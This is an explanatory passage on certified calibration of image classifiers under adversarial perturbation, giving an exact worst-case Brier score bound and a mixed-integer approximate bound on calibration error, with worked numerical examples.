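The certificates guarantee that, within radius R of an image, the predicted label can't change and the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Randomized smoothing provides both guarantees. The results cover only predictions with a certified radius of at least R, so they exclude images close to a decision boundary.

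#### An exact bound on the Brier score

The top-label Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Since the labels are fixed, the attacker can do the most damage by moving every correct prediction to its lower limit and every wrong one to its upper limit. The worst possible score is therefore

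$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

Nine correct predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and one wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.85 have a Brier score of 0.075. With σ and R both at 0.25, the simple smoothing formula guarantees that confidence stays at least 0.74 for the correct predictions and at most 0.98 for the wrong one, so no attack within that radius can raise the score above about 0.156. This is the tightest bound that follows from these limits, but an actual attack may not be able to reach all of them.

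#### An approximate bound on calibration error

The confidences that maximise the Brier score may not maximise the ECE, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose one correct prediction can have any confidence from 0.70 to 0.90, one wrong prediction can have any confidence from 0.50 to 0.72, and the bins are 0.1 wide. The Brier score is highest when the correct prediction is at 0.70 and the wrong one is at 0.72, which puts both in the same bin. That bin has an accuracy of 0.5 and an average confidence of 0.71, so the ECE is 0.21. If the attacker moves the wrong prediction to 0.69 instead, the two fall into different bins, with gaps of 0.30 and 0.69, and the ECE rises to 0.495.

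Finding the worst case means choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction at the same time. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous values, and solve it numerically. They call the result the approximate certified calibration error. If the solver misses the true maximum, the result will be too low, and a real attack could exceed it. It is therefore only an estimate of the worst case, unlike the bound on the Brier score, which is guaranteed.

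Emde and colleagues also train classifiers on examples generated by their method. This adversarial calibration training uses attacks that maximise the Brier score or the approximate calibration error, and they report that it can improve certified calibration. It is designed to improve the quantity that the certificate measures, whereas ordinary adversarial training protects calibration only as a side effect.
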